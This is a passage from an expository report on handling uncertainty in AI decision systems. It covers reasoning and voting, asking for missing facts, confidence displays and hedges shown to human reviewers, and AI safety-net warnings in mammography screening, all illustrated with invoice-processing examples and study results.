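On the 7,800 generated cases in *DecisionPivot*, the largest AutoThink model answered 39% directly and got 96% of them right. On the other 61%, the flagged cases, reasoning raised its accuracy from 57% to 93%. Reasoning corrected 1,783 wrong answers, about 87% of those flagged, and changed 94 right answers to wrong ones, about 3.5% of the right answers flagged. Few human reviewers are likely to do as well on such cases, because the answers follow from written rules and arithmetic.

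The benefit is smaller when measured against the best model that answers in one pass. AutoThink solved 86.9% of the groups of related cases, where a group counts as solved only if every answer is right, and its sister model Instant solved 75.4%. On single cases, AutoThink was 7.6 points more accurate than Instant but about 22 points more accurate than its own initial answers, because those were right only 72% of the time, compared with 86.4% for Instant. Comparing a second attempt only with the same model's first attempt can therefore exaggerate its value.

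Reasoning helped most with calculations that one-pass models get wrong. When the current time determined the order of a queue, four one-pass models solved none of the groups, while AutoThink solved 85%. On the benchmark's 35 public tasks, AutoThink wrote out its reasoning for about two-thirds of the cases but did no better than Instant, scoring 58.9 against 59.4. On another collection of public tasks, the Decision Index, it scored 73.4 against Instant's 72.8, but Zhuang and colleagues report that repeated training runs of the same model can differ by about as much. Many public tasks probably depend on knowledge or judgement that extra calculation does not supply, so reasoning may not resolve a case that a low top probability marks as doubtful.

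Models trained to answer in one pass can also lose the ability to reason. Before further training, a 4-billion-parameter decision model wrote little or nothing on about 40% of the questions where it was supposed to reason, and a 9-billion-parameter model reached the length limit on about 70%. Zhuang and colleagues trained them with example reasoning and then with reinforcement learning that penalised very long reasoning. When the penalty started at 512 tokens, the smaller model's share of solved groups fell from 60.4% to 52.9%. Starting it at 3,072 tokens kept the share at 59.9%, so a tight limit saves computation but worsens results on the cases that need more of it.

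The reasoning involves random sampling, so repeating it can change the answer. In a second run, the largest AutoThink model solved almost the same share of groups (87.2%), but 5.6% of its individual answers changed.

### Sampling again and selecting the best attempt

A developer can use this variation by sampling several attempts and taking the majority answer. Voting amplifies whatever the model tends to answer. On a question with two options, the majority of five independent attempts is right 68% of the time if each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, but only 32% of the time if each has a 40% chance. Voting therefore helps overall only if the answer the model tends to give is right in more of the flagged cases than it is wrong.

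The program can also give more weight to confident attempts, or drop the least confident ones before they finish. Suppose six attempts answer "pay" with an average confidence of 0.55 and four answer "hold" with an average of 0.90. A plain vote gives "pay" by 6 to 4, but a vote weighted by confidence gives "hold" by 3.6 to 3.3. Weighting or dropping attempts improves accuracy only if right attempts tend to have higher confidence than wrong attempts *at the same question*. The usual AUROC doesn't test this, because it compares answers to different questions. A signal can have a high AUROC just by separating easy questions from hard ones, and still be useless for choosing between two attempts at a hard one. A developer should measure how well confidence ranks right attempts above wrong ones within each question before using it to drop attempts.

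Selecting the highest-scoring response also changes how often responses with a given confidence are right. Zhuang and colleagues used a 9-billion-parameter model to check candidate responses. When they evaluated each response separately, those with a confidence of 80–90% were right 92% of the time. When they took the highest-scoring of 32 candidates, the selected responses in that confidence range were right only 78% of the time.

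The highest of many scores is often too high by chance. Suppose all 32 candidates are wrong, and each independently has a 2% chance of scoring above 0.80. At least one will score that high 48% of the time, and in those cases the program will select a wrong answer with high confidence.

The remedy is to calibrate the final answers, after selection, instead of the individual scores. Using such a method, Zhuang and colleagues reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy to at most 2.7 points in all 184 settings they tested. The same applies to any pipeline that repeats or escalates decisions, so a company that adds a backup model or a vote needs a new graded sample to set the cut-off for the final answers.

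### Getting a missing fact, asking or stopping

More computation can't supply a fact that is missing from the input. For the invoice that reads only "consulting, October", the program could ask the supplier for a contract number. Suppose the top probability is 0.52, a wrong decision costs 100, and the question costs 5, including the delay. If the answer would leave a 2% chance of error, asking has an expected cost of 7, compared with 48 for acting now. If there is only a 70% chance of getting an answer in time, the expected cost is

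5 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 48 = 20.8

which is still less than half the cost of acting. At a top probability of 0.96, the expected cost of acting is 4, so even a perfect answer would not be worth the question.

The program should also ask only questions whose answers could change its decision. If it would pay under either contract, knowing the contract number wouldn't help it decide, however uncertain it is about the number. A developer can check this in advance by running the decision once with each possible answer and seeing whether the choice changes.

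Sometimes the documents already contain the missing fact, but it needs to be made explicit. A low-confidence decision can then be repeated with the model's own factual answers added. This corrected many of Jev's errors in the test by Li and colleagues, and it costs much less than asking a person.

An agent that takes many steps needs different cut-offs for different steps. If each of 20 steps has an independent 2% chance of error, there is a 33% chance of at least one error, but most of those errors may be harmless. Suppose asking the user a question counts as a loss of 5, a wrong database search as a loss of 2 because the agent has to repeat it, and a wrong transfer as a loss of 1,000. Asking about a search is then never worthwhile, but asking about a transfer is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 0.5%, assuming the user's answer is perfectly reliable. An agent with one cut-off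 for both would either interrupt the user constantly or send transfers that someone should have checked.

The best time to pause is therefore just before a step that is hard to undo. The agent should check more than its confidence in that step. It calculates its probability for "send the transfer" as if its record of earlier steps were right, so it may remain confident even if it has misidentified the supplier. Showing the user the supplier, the amount and the bank account gives them a chance to notice such a mistake.

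If nobody can answer, the program needs a safe default. Holding an invoice is a reasonable default when a late payment costs 5 and a fraudulent one costs 100, but not when a missed payment would stop production.

A program can also give a less specific answer. In the routing model designed by Antunes and colleagues, choosing "none of these" at the top level sends a court letter to someone who sorts it by hand. Choosing it within a department sends the letter to that department, so the letter still gets closer to the right reader than if the program had declined to answer.

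A less specific question can be harder for a model, though. In tests by Rafe and Das, Jev chose the right intent out of 150 for 91.3% of the messages, but when asked to choose from ten broader domains, it was right for only 70.3%. A correct intent always gives the correct domain, so taking the domain from Jev's chosen intent would have been right at least 91.3% of the time. If a program has the probabilities for the specific options, it can add them up by department instead of asking a separate question.

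### When another attempt repeats the error

Some flagged errors remain after every automatic remedy has been tried. The most obvious example is an error by a decision model that does not sample, because running it again on the same input returns the same answer. Changing the wording or the order of the options may change the answer, but the change alone is no reason to trust the new one.

Models that do sample can also repeat their mistakes when they lack knowledge. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, kept repeating many of its mistakes about Wu and Xiao's invented vocabularies. A stronger model would probably do little better without the definitions, because the answer depends on a made-up meaning.

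A second model helps less when cases are ambiguous. On the doubtful intent messages that Jev escalated to Gemma, Gemma was about 11 points more accurate than Jev. On the doubtful office-work decisions, it was only about 4 points more accurate. When asked again, the AI model that supplied the reference answers for the office work matched its earlier answers only 73.5% of the time. Many of those cases may have no clear right answer, so a company would do better to clarify its policy than to pay for another model.

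Repeated errors also make agreement misleading. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of a set of yes/no decisions. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If the backup model always makes the same errors as the starting model, they agree on everything and are still right only 80% of the time. A program that removes the flag whenever the models agree would then accept every error it had flagged. Before using agreement to remove flags, a developer should measure the error rate on a graded sample of flagged decisions where the two attempts agree. If that rate is above the cost rule's limit, these decisions should stay in the review queue.

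## Showing confidence, alternatives or highlights to the person who decides

When a flagged decision reaches a person, the company must choose what to show them. The clerk who reviews invoices could see the program's confidence, a list of alternatives, a sentence expressing doubt, or an explanation with the doubtful parts highlighted. Each of these reduces errors only if the clerk notices the signal, relies less on flagged outputs than on others, and judges the flagged cases more accurately than the program does.

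In the earlier example, the program flagged 200 invoices, and its answers were correct for 130 of them, or 65%. A clerk who ignores the program's answers on these invoices will reduce errors only if they are right more than 65% of the time. The clerk's accuracy on ordinary invoices is a poor guide to their accuracy on these, because cases that are hard for the program are often hard for people too.

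Accepting a wrong output is called over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. A display can reduce the first without improving decisions. Suppose a clerk reviews all 1,000 invoices, 900 of which the program got right, and always finds the right answer after rejecting a wrong one:

| | Without confidence | With confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, out of 900 | 855 (95%) | 837 (93%) |
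| Wrong outputs accepted, out of 100 | 80 (80%) | 62 (62%) |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 20 | 38 |
| Right final decisions | 875 | 875 |

Over-reliance falls from 80% to 62%, which adds 18 corrections, but the clerk also rejects 18 more right answers, so the two cancel out. With or without the display, the clerk makes fewer right decisions than the 900 the program would make alone. Right outputs outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so the display helps only if it lowers the acceptance rate for wrong outputs by more than nine times as much as for right ones.

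### A confidence number beside the recommendation

An early experiment, *Effect of confidence and explanation on accuracy and trust calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), met the first two conditions but not the third. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), people in the experiment who saw a confidence score accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Their decisions did not improve, because they also struggled with the cases on which the model had low confidence. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) then tested adding explanations, which made people more likely to accept recommendations but gave no better results than showing confidence alone.

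Newer experiments use language models, and their results depend on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 science and engineering students ten questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. ChatGPT-5 had answered six of the ten correctly. Each student saw its answers in one of four forms:

| Display | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Final accuracy |
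|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The probabilities had the same kind of effect as the display in the invoice example. Students who saw them corrected more wrong answers than students who saw only the answer, which raised accuracy by 3 points, but they also rejected more right answers, which lowered it by 4.5 points. With only 20 students per group, differences this small could be due to chance. The probabilities were also a weak signal, because ChatGPT-5 often gave wrong answers a very high probability.

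Only the students who saw the AI's explanations did better than the AI's 60%, but they still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. Their improvement goes against the older finding that explanations add nothing. One reason may be that the model had to assess every answer choice, not just the one it picked.

Cohen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with visual puzzles, in which 100 students chose the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. Students without AI help got 24.6% right. Those who saw an AI's answers, which were again right 60% of the time, got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, depending on the display. The group that saw probabilities had the highest accuracy, but the differences between displays were not statistically significant. The comparison is also imperfect because the researchers selected the puzzles separately for each display and used two different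 models.

In both experiments, the students saw the AI's answer before giving their own. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) recorded an unaided answer first. In 24 matches, teams drawn from 23 experienced trivia players answered questions, saw the answers of two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. In one match, a team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen, the right answer, with 87%. The team had already said nitrogen and kept that answer.

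The teams did better than either the people or the AIs alone. The confidence scores probably contributed little, because when the people and an AI disagreed, using the scores to pick an answer was barely better than chance. But all the teams saw scores, so the experiment can't show how the teams would have done without them.

People may learn more from a system's record than from its stated confidence. Poelitz and colleagues cite a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the accuracy people observed affected whether they accepted answers more than the model's stated confidence did. The trivia teams behaved similarly. In another part of each match, the AI teammates could answer on their own unless the team muted them, and an AI's recent accuracy best predicted whether its team muted it. But learning from the record is slow. Teams made 73% of their muting decisions later than would have been best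 for their score, and by then the AI might already have lost points.

### A short list of alternatives

A program can show a prediction set instead of one recommendation. This is a list of options built to contain the right one at a chosen long-run rate. A long list signals doubt, and the clerk can see which options to compare.

Three randomised experiments published in 2024 tested whether prediction sets help people make decisions. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell and colleagues found that people were more accurate with sets whose size varied with the model's uncertainty than with fixed-size sets that contained the right answer equally often. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues compared prediction sets with the model's top answer and with a fixed number of top answers.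 On easy images, prediction sets were no better than the other displays and sometimes worse. They helped most with images unlike the model's training data, especially when the sets were small.

In the third experiment, from Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez's *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, 2,751 people labeled images. Those who had to choose from the prediction set did better than those who could choose any label.

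Restricting a clerk to the options in the set can improve accuracy. Suppose the set contains the right option 90% of the time. A clerk who is free to choose outside it finds the right option in 20% of the cases where the set lacks it, which raises accuracy by 2 percentage points. The same clerk abandons a right choice for something outside the set in 5% of the cases where the set contains the right option, which lowers accuracy by 4.5 points. Freedom to leave the set would improve this clerk's accuracy only if the first rate were more than nine times the second.

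The balance could be different for experts, or when the set contains the right option less often than intended. In the trivia matches, the teams could give an answer that nobody had suggested. When neither the team nor its AI teammates were right at first, the team still reached the right answer 5.5% of the time, which it could not have done if restricted to the answers already suggested. A company that restricts the clerk's choice also needs to give the clerk a way to report that none of the options fits, as with the shipping invoice that belongs to no existing category.

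A list can also reinforce a mistake. When a trivia team had a wrong answer and one AI teammate agreed with it while the other had the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Showing an invoice clerk two models' answers could have the same effect if one model repeats the clerk's error, so the clerk should know whether the models tend to make the same mistakes.

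### Doubt expressed in words

A language model's answer can also include an expression of doubt. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and were more accurate. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) notes that impersonal wording, such as "there is an uncertainty, but", was less effective.

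Words can help only if they accompany right and wrong answers at different rates. Poelitz and colleagues tested this with a task in which a person sees a target pattern and describes the pieces needed to build it, and an AI model chooses among 24 similar pieces. The person can't see which piece the AI has placed. If the person asks for the pink spiral piece and there are two, the AI has to guess or ask.

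The researchers showed 210 people recordings of this task and asked whether they would accept each placement. The groups saw different messages from the AI:

- With the original messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong placements and could not tell right from wrong.
- With a precise description of every piece and a hedge on the wrong placements, they accepted 36% of the wrong placements and 74% of the right ones.
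- When the hedges instead followed the model's own uncertainty, people gave way to them but did not make better decisions.

In the second group, the researchers knew which placements were wrong and chose where to put the hedges, so the result is an upper limit on what hedging could achieve with these messages. The model's own uncertainty had an AUROC of only about 0.55 for finding its errors.

A hedge that appears on 55% of wrong answers and 45% of right ones has an AUROC of 0.55. Such a hedge could do harm if, for example, people accept 80% of answers without a hedge and 40% of answers with one.

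| | No hedge | Perfectly placed hedge | Hedge with AUROC 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 80% | 40% | 58% |
| Right answers accepted | 80% | 80% | 62% |
| Correct judgements, if 80% of answers are right | 68% | 76% | 58% |

The poorly placed hedge reduces over-reliance by 22 points but makes people's judgements worse overall, because most of the answers it leads them to doubt are correct. A developer can do this calculation before a trial, using the signal's results on a graded sample and a guess at how strongly people will react.

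The models in the same research rarely expressed doubt without being told to. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification in 3.5% of turns and GPT-5 in 16.7%, and both acted on most of the turns where they were most uncertain. A company that wants doubt expressed in words should therefore compute the uncertainty signal separately and have code decide when to add the wording.

A warning that appears on every answer isn't a local signal, because it is the same for right and wrong answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people deal with AI errors and finds that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study it covers, medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as often with the notice that it can make mistakes as without it. Descriptions of the kinds of case in which a system tends to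 fail worked better, and helped people detect errors in three tasks. For the invoice program, a note that it often misreads charges from shipping agents would be more useful than a permanent reminder to check its work.

### Marked words and reasoning steps

A long answer can be mostly right but wrong in one place. Marking the doubtful part should save time on checking, but only if the marks are where the errors are.

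In *Generation probabilities are not enough*, Vasconcelos and colleagues had thirty programmers work with a tool that suggested code, and compared two ways to choose which tokens to highlight. Highlighting the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability was no better than no highlighting. Highlighting the tokens that a programmer was most likely to edit, according to a separate prediction, led to faster work and more targeted edits. The display was similar in both cases, so the benefit came from what the highlights predicted.

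Token probability is a poor guide to errors because it measures how predictable the wording is. Suppose the invoice program writes, "The framework contract covers this work," when a different contract applies. The word "covers" may have a low probability because "includes" would also fit, while "framework" has a high one. The clerk would then see "covers" marked but not the wrong contract name.

Villavicencio and colleagues ran the fullest comparison of displays. They recruited 192 people in the United States who had used language models before and did not work in medicine; nearly all had a university degree. Each person answered eight difficult yes/no medical questions with help from answers that GPT-4o mini had written in advance, four of them right and four wrong. People could follow links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

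There were four groups of 48 people, and all of them saw the same answers:

1. One group saw no uncertainty information.
2. One group saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. The model had stated the score itself.
3. One group saw a diagram of the answer's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with an uncertainty score that came from the model's own estimates.
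4. One group saw the words of the answer shaded in red according to their token probabilities, with darker red for less likely words.

| Display | Agreed with AI, all | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Final accuracy | Confidence in own answer, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Single score | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
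| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Words | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Marking words as a warning instead increased agreement with the AI by about 6 points, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Half the answers were wrong, so the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level marks reassure readers about parts of the answer. Someone who sees a few red words may conclude that the unmarked rest is safe.

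Marking the reasoning steps left agreement almost unchanged but reduced outside checking. People searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% without uncertainty information. They also clicked fewer links, but the paper's figures conflict on how many fewer. The paper reports an overall rate of 31.8% for this group, but rates of 11.8% and 20.4% when it divides the questions by whether the AI was right. People in this group were also more likely to say they had based their decision on the AI's answer. They may have used the diagram instead of checking, even though it came from the same model as the answer.

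The single score and the reasoning steps both made people less confident in their own answers, but no difference in accuracy was statistically significant. With 384 answers per group, the 95% margin of error for a difference between two groups would be about 7 percentage points even if the answers were independent. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit from these displays, but not a modest one.

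The study also can't isolate the effect of the level of detail, because each display used a different layout and a different method of computing uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues combined these deliberately, since real systems do the same. But the result doesn't show that marking words is a bad idea for someone with a better word-level signal.

Highlights have helped people in a task where the doubtful items were easy to check. In research by Spatharioti and colleagues, people used a language model to find information about cars before choosing one. Highlighting figures according to the model's confidence made people more likely to spot wrong information and improved their choices. A reader can look up a car's cargo space in seconds, but a layperson may be unable to settle a medical question even after a long search.

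### How people form their own confidence

A clerk's own confidence also affects how he or she uses advice. In a further experiment, Cohen and colleagues had 27 students answer visual puzzles, see an AI's answer, and then see an explanation. When their first answer differed from the AI's, students switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time if their confidence was at the lowest of five levels, but 35.9% of the time if it was at the highest. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% without raising confidence. The explanation then raised confidence but not accuracy, so a clerk's certainty after reading an explanation is weak evidence that the decision is right.

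The usual theory is that people's confidence reflects how likely they think they are to be right, which is the human equivalent of the top probability. With two options, the top probability and the margin rank cases identically, so Li and Ma (2020) used three options in *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis*. Participants saw three groups of coloured dots and one black dot, judged which group the black dot belonged to, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

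The researchers then compared three models of these ratings, based on the top probability, the margin and the entropy. All three chose the group with the highest probability, so they differed only in how they calculated confidence. The margin model fitted the ratings best in all three experiments, including one in which participants learned the right answer after each choice. People were less confident when the second-best group was close behind, regardless of the best group's probability.

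If clerks base their confidence on the margin between the two highest probabilities, they will misjudge some cases. A calibrated program might give probabilities of (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) for invoice A and (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) for invoice B, where the first number is the probability that paying is correct. Paying is equally risky for both, but a clerk who sees all three probabilities would feel surer about B because its margin is larger.

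A later experiment, with more options and more natural images, also suggests that people's confidence depends on the gap between the top two options. *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* (Shekhar, Fung and colleagues, 2025) had 60 people identify noisy handwritten digits from 1 to 8. It used a neural network that imitates human choices to estimate the evidence for each digit, then compared seven ways to turn this evidence into confidence. The difference in raw evidence between the top two digits matched people's confidence best. It did better than the margin in probability and the entropy, and much better than the top probability. Raw evidence resembles logits more than probabilities, so human confidence may be closer to a logit margin. This conclusion depends on how well the network represents what people see.

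Options that people almost never choose can also affect confidence. In *The presence of irrelevant alternatives paradoxically increases confidence in perceptual decisions*, Comay, Della Bella and colleagues asked 99 people to pick the largest of two or three shapes. The third shape was always much smaller than the others, and people chose it in only 7 of 11,751 trials. Adding it made 72 of the 99 people more confident on average, but no more accurate.

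The margin can't explain this result, because adding a very unlikely option leaves the gap between the best two almost unchanged. People may instead compare the best option with the average of the others. Suppose two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, so the first leads by 0.10. Adding an option with a probability of 0 lowers the average of the others to 0.225 and raises the lead over that average to 0.325. Comay and colleagues did not find the effect in a task like Li and Ma's, so it may be limited to some kinds of judgement. The effect is still a reason to test a display with and without its least likely options.

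People also retain some knowledge of the options they reject. *Decisions Are Based on Less Information Than Metacognitive Judgments in Multialternative Contexts* (Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld, 2025) reports that people who chose wrongly among 4 or 12 shapes did better than chance on a second guess, made without seeing the shapes again. Their confidence in the second guess drew on more information than the guess itself did. This suggests also asking a clerk for a second choice, because it may be informative when the first is wrong.

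### Whether to show the margin

None of these experiments showed people the margin. Cohen and colleagues came closest, because people who saw the probability of every option could have worked it out. Research on human confidence gives a reason to test showing the margin, since people already seem to use the gap between the best two options. But participants in that research judged dots, digits and shapes for themselves, and reading a number about someone else's decision may work differently.

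Showing only the margin could also mislead. Invoice B would look safer than invoice A, and a clerk might take a margin of 0.25 to mean a 25% chance of being right. A display such as "pay 50%, hold 45%" avoids that misreading and shows the clerk which two options to compare. For invoice B, the display should list all three options, because the second and third are tied at 25%.

The margin may be more useful for deciding which cases a person should see. Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened in the visual puzzles if code had accepted the AI's answer whenever its margin was above 10 percentage points, and kept the student's answer otherwise. They chose this threshold before looking at the students' results.

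| | Students who saw probabilities | With the margin rule |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers accepted | 75.8% | 95.0% |
| Wrong AI answers corrected | 37.5% | 31.2% |
| Final accuracy | 60.5% | 69.5% |

The rule corrected slightly fewer errors, which lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, but it stopped the students from rejecting many right answers, which raised accuracy by 11.5 points. The students could see the margins and still overruled the AI in cases where it was usually right. The rule has not been tested in its own trial, since the calculation reused the answers of the same 20 students. Still, the result suggests that a company can lose more accuracy when people overrule clear cases than it gains from their corrections.

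### Why the results differ

Signal quality has the most direct evidence behind it. Poelitz and colleagues kept the placements and the wording of the hedge the same and changed only which placements were hedged. The benefit disappeared when the hedges followed the model's own uncertainty. Vasconcelos and colleagues found a similar contrast with highlights. Poor signals can also explain the weak results for the LSAT and medical questions, because the model was often confident when it was wrong and nobody had calibrated its probabilities against graded answers, though calibration alone would not have fixed a poor ranking.

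Better signals could not have fixed some of these results, because the people and the models shared weaknesses. In the experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, people responded sensibly to the confidence score but had no better answers to replace the model's. One participant in the medical experiment reported checking carefully and being very confident, yet got only half the questions right. The trivia teams had a better chance because people and AIs found different questions hard. This was partly because the question writers tried to make each side's strengths cover the other's gaps, so ordinary work may offer less of this advantage.

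Blanchard and colleagues conclude that the more dependable aids make checking easier. Source citations are associated with less reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. An invoice display that opens the relevant line of the purchase order would therefore help more than a paragraph about why the amount is correct. The diagram of reasoning steps may have failed because it gave people more to read without making the facts easier to check.

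The evidence on format is the weakest. Displays usually differ in their underlying signal as well as their appearance, so a bad result for red shading may be due to the token probabilities behind it. A fair test would show the same signal for the same cases as a number, as words and as a mark.

Many studies also don't show which condition for a benefit was unmet. Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly all of them measure reliance, but few measure whether people doubted an answer or checked it. A display that people ignore may be badly designed, whereas people who notice it, check and still get the answer wrong need better information or more expertise.

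A company can separate these possibilities by assigning clerks to displays at random and recording each clerk's first answer, the documents they open and their final answer. The trial has to be large enough to measure accuracy, which takes more invoices than measuring reliance. In the invoice example at the start, detecting a drop in acceptance of wrong outputs from 80% to 62% takes about 100 wrong outputs per group, or about 1,000 invoices if one in ten is wrong. Detecting a rise in final accuracy from 87% to 89% takes about 4,200 invoices per group. Both figures assume independent decisions, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A trial of 1,000 invoices per group could therefore show that a display makes clerks accept fewer wrong outputs without showing whether it reduces errors overall.

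## Warning a person whose own choice looks wrong

A company can also reverse the order, so that the clerk decides first and the program stays silent unless it strongly disagrees. For invoices, the steps would be:

1. The clerk chooses to pay, hold or reject the invoice, and the software records the choice.
2. The program scores the same options without showing the result.
3. Code subtracts the probability of the clerk's choice from the top probability.
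4. If the gap is above a cut-off, a warning appears and opens the documents that bear on the disagreement.
5. The clerk keeps or changes the choice before the payment goes out.

Suppose the clerk chooses "hold" for two invoices. For the first, the program gives 0.50 for pay, 0.45 for hold and 0.05 for reject. The gap between pay and hold is 0.05, so the program doesn't warn the clerk. For the second, it gives 0.97 for pay, 0.02 for hold and 0.01 for reject. The gap is 0.95, so the program warns the clerk.

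Advice shown before people decide can pull their judgement towards it, an effect called anchoring. A clerk who sees "pay" first may look only for reasons to pay. A clerk who decides first avoids this, but has to work through every invoice unaided and may then defend the answer they chose. In Cohen and colleagues' tests with visual puzzles, the students who were most confident in their first answer switched to a conflicting AI answer only about a third of the time.

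### How strong the disagreement should be

The program's probability doesn't take the clerk's judgement into account. Suppose the only options are pay and hold. The clerk wrongly holds 5% of the invoices that should be paid and correctly holds 90% of those that should be held. The clerk now holds an invoice to which the program gives 0.97 for "pay". If the program is calibrated and the two make errors independently, the odds that paying is right are

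(0.97 × 0.05) / (0.03 × 0.90) = 1.8

which is a probability of 64%. If the program had given "pay" 0.80, the probability would be only 18%, and the clerk would usually be right to ignore the warning. A program that is fairly sure should therefore often keep quiet when a competent person disagrees. The independence assumption rarely holds exactly, so a developer should collect real disagreements, find out who was right, and set the cut-off on those.

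When mistakes are rare, many warnings are false alarms, even from a good system. Suppose a clerk makes 1,000 choices and gets 2% of them wrong. A warning that catches 80% of the wrong choices and fires on 5% of the right ones will appear for 16 wrong choices and 49 right ones, so about one warning in four is justified.

| Wrong choices | Right choices that get a warning | Justified warnings | False alarms | Share justified |
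|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 2% | 1% | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| 10% | 5% | 80 | 45 | 64% |

With the warnings in the first row, a clerk who corrects 60% of the 16 flagged errors and wrongly changes 5% of the 49 flagged correct choices reduces the total from 20 errors to about 13. If the clerk is tired of false alarms and corrects only 20% of the flagged errors, about 19 errors remain.

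### A safety net in German breast screening

The largest field study of such a warning is PRAIM, which Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall her for further tests. The study covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

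Radiologists could read a scan in their usual software or in a viewer from the company Vara, which had two AI features. One tagged the least suspicious scans "normal" before anyone read them. The other, the safety net, showed an alert when a radiologist marked a scan as unsuspicious but the AI score was very high. The viewer also marked the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Vara had set the score threshold on older scans so that about 1.5% of scans would exceed it.

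At least one radiologist used the viewer for 260,739 women:

| Stage | Women | Share of the AI group |
|---|---|---|
| AI score above the threshold | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Alert shown | 2,233 | 0.9% |
| Radiologist changed the assessment | 1,077 | 0.4% |
| Woman recalled | 541 | 0.2% |
| Cancer found | 204 | 0.08% |

An alert appeared for about one woman in 117, and radiologists changed their assessment after 48% of the alerts. At least 9% of the alerts pointed to a cancer. The true share could be higher, because nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 women whose alerts were rejected had cancer. Among women recalled after an alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group. The alerts also took time. The median reading time was 99 seconds for safety-net scans and 30 seconds for scans with neither a tag nor an alert.

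After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate did not rise. The 204 cancers found after a safety-net alert amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, so the alerts could account for most of the increase. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, but some might have been found anyway if the other radiologist had marked the scan as suspicious.

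The radiologists chose which viewer to use for each scan, often after seeing the "normal" tag in their worklist. Some read the scans tagged normal in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan and reweight the data by the pair of radiologists and the AI's tag. Their checks, including one with a placebo intervention, support the correction, but it can't replace random assignment. They also tested both features together. Some of the co-authors work for Vara.

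The study also cannot show whether deciding first prevented anchoring. The "normal" tags allow a partial comparison, because radiologists saw them before reading the scans. Among tagged scans, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.23 in the comparison group. This is weak evidence that the tag made them less careful, because there were only 45 cancers in total, the radiologists had partly selected the groups themselves, and they recalled slightly more of the tagged women in the AI group (12.3 per 1,000 against 10.8).

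Finding more cancers also doesn't prove that women benefit. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds after a scan that seemed clear. Measuring this in PRAIM will take two to three years of follow-up.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish randomised trial that compared AI-supported mammography screening with standard reading by two radiologists. According to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. But the trial used AI to assign each scan to one or two radiologists before they read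 it, so the result is not evidence for warnings given after a decision.

### Green, yellow and red in Kenyan clinics

Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whoosh in an infant's chest, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said that on any other day she would have missed the problem and sent the child home. She credits AI Consult, a tool that double-checks her work.

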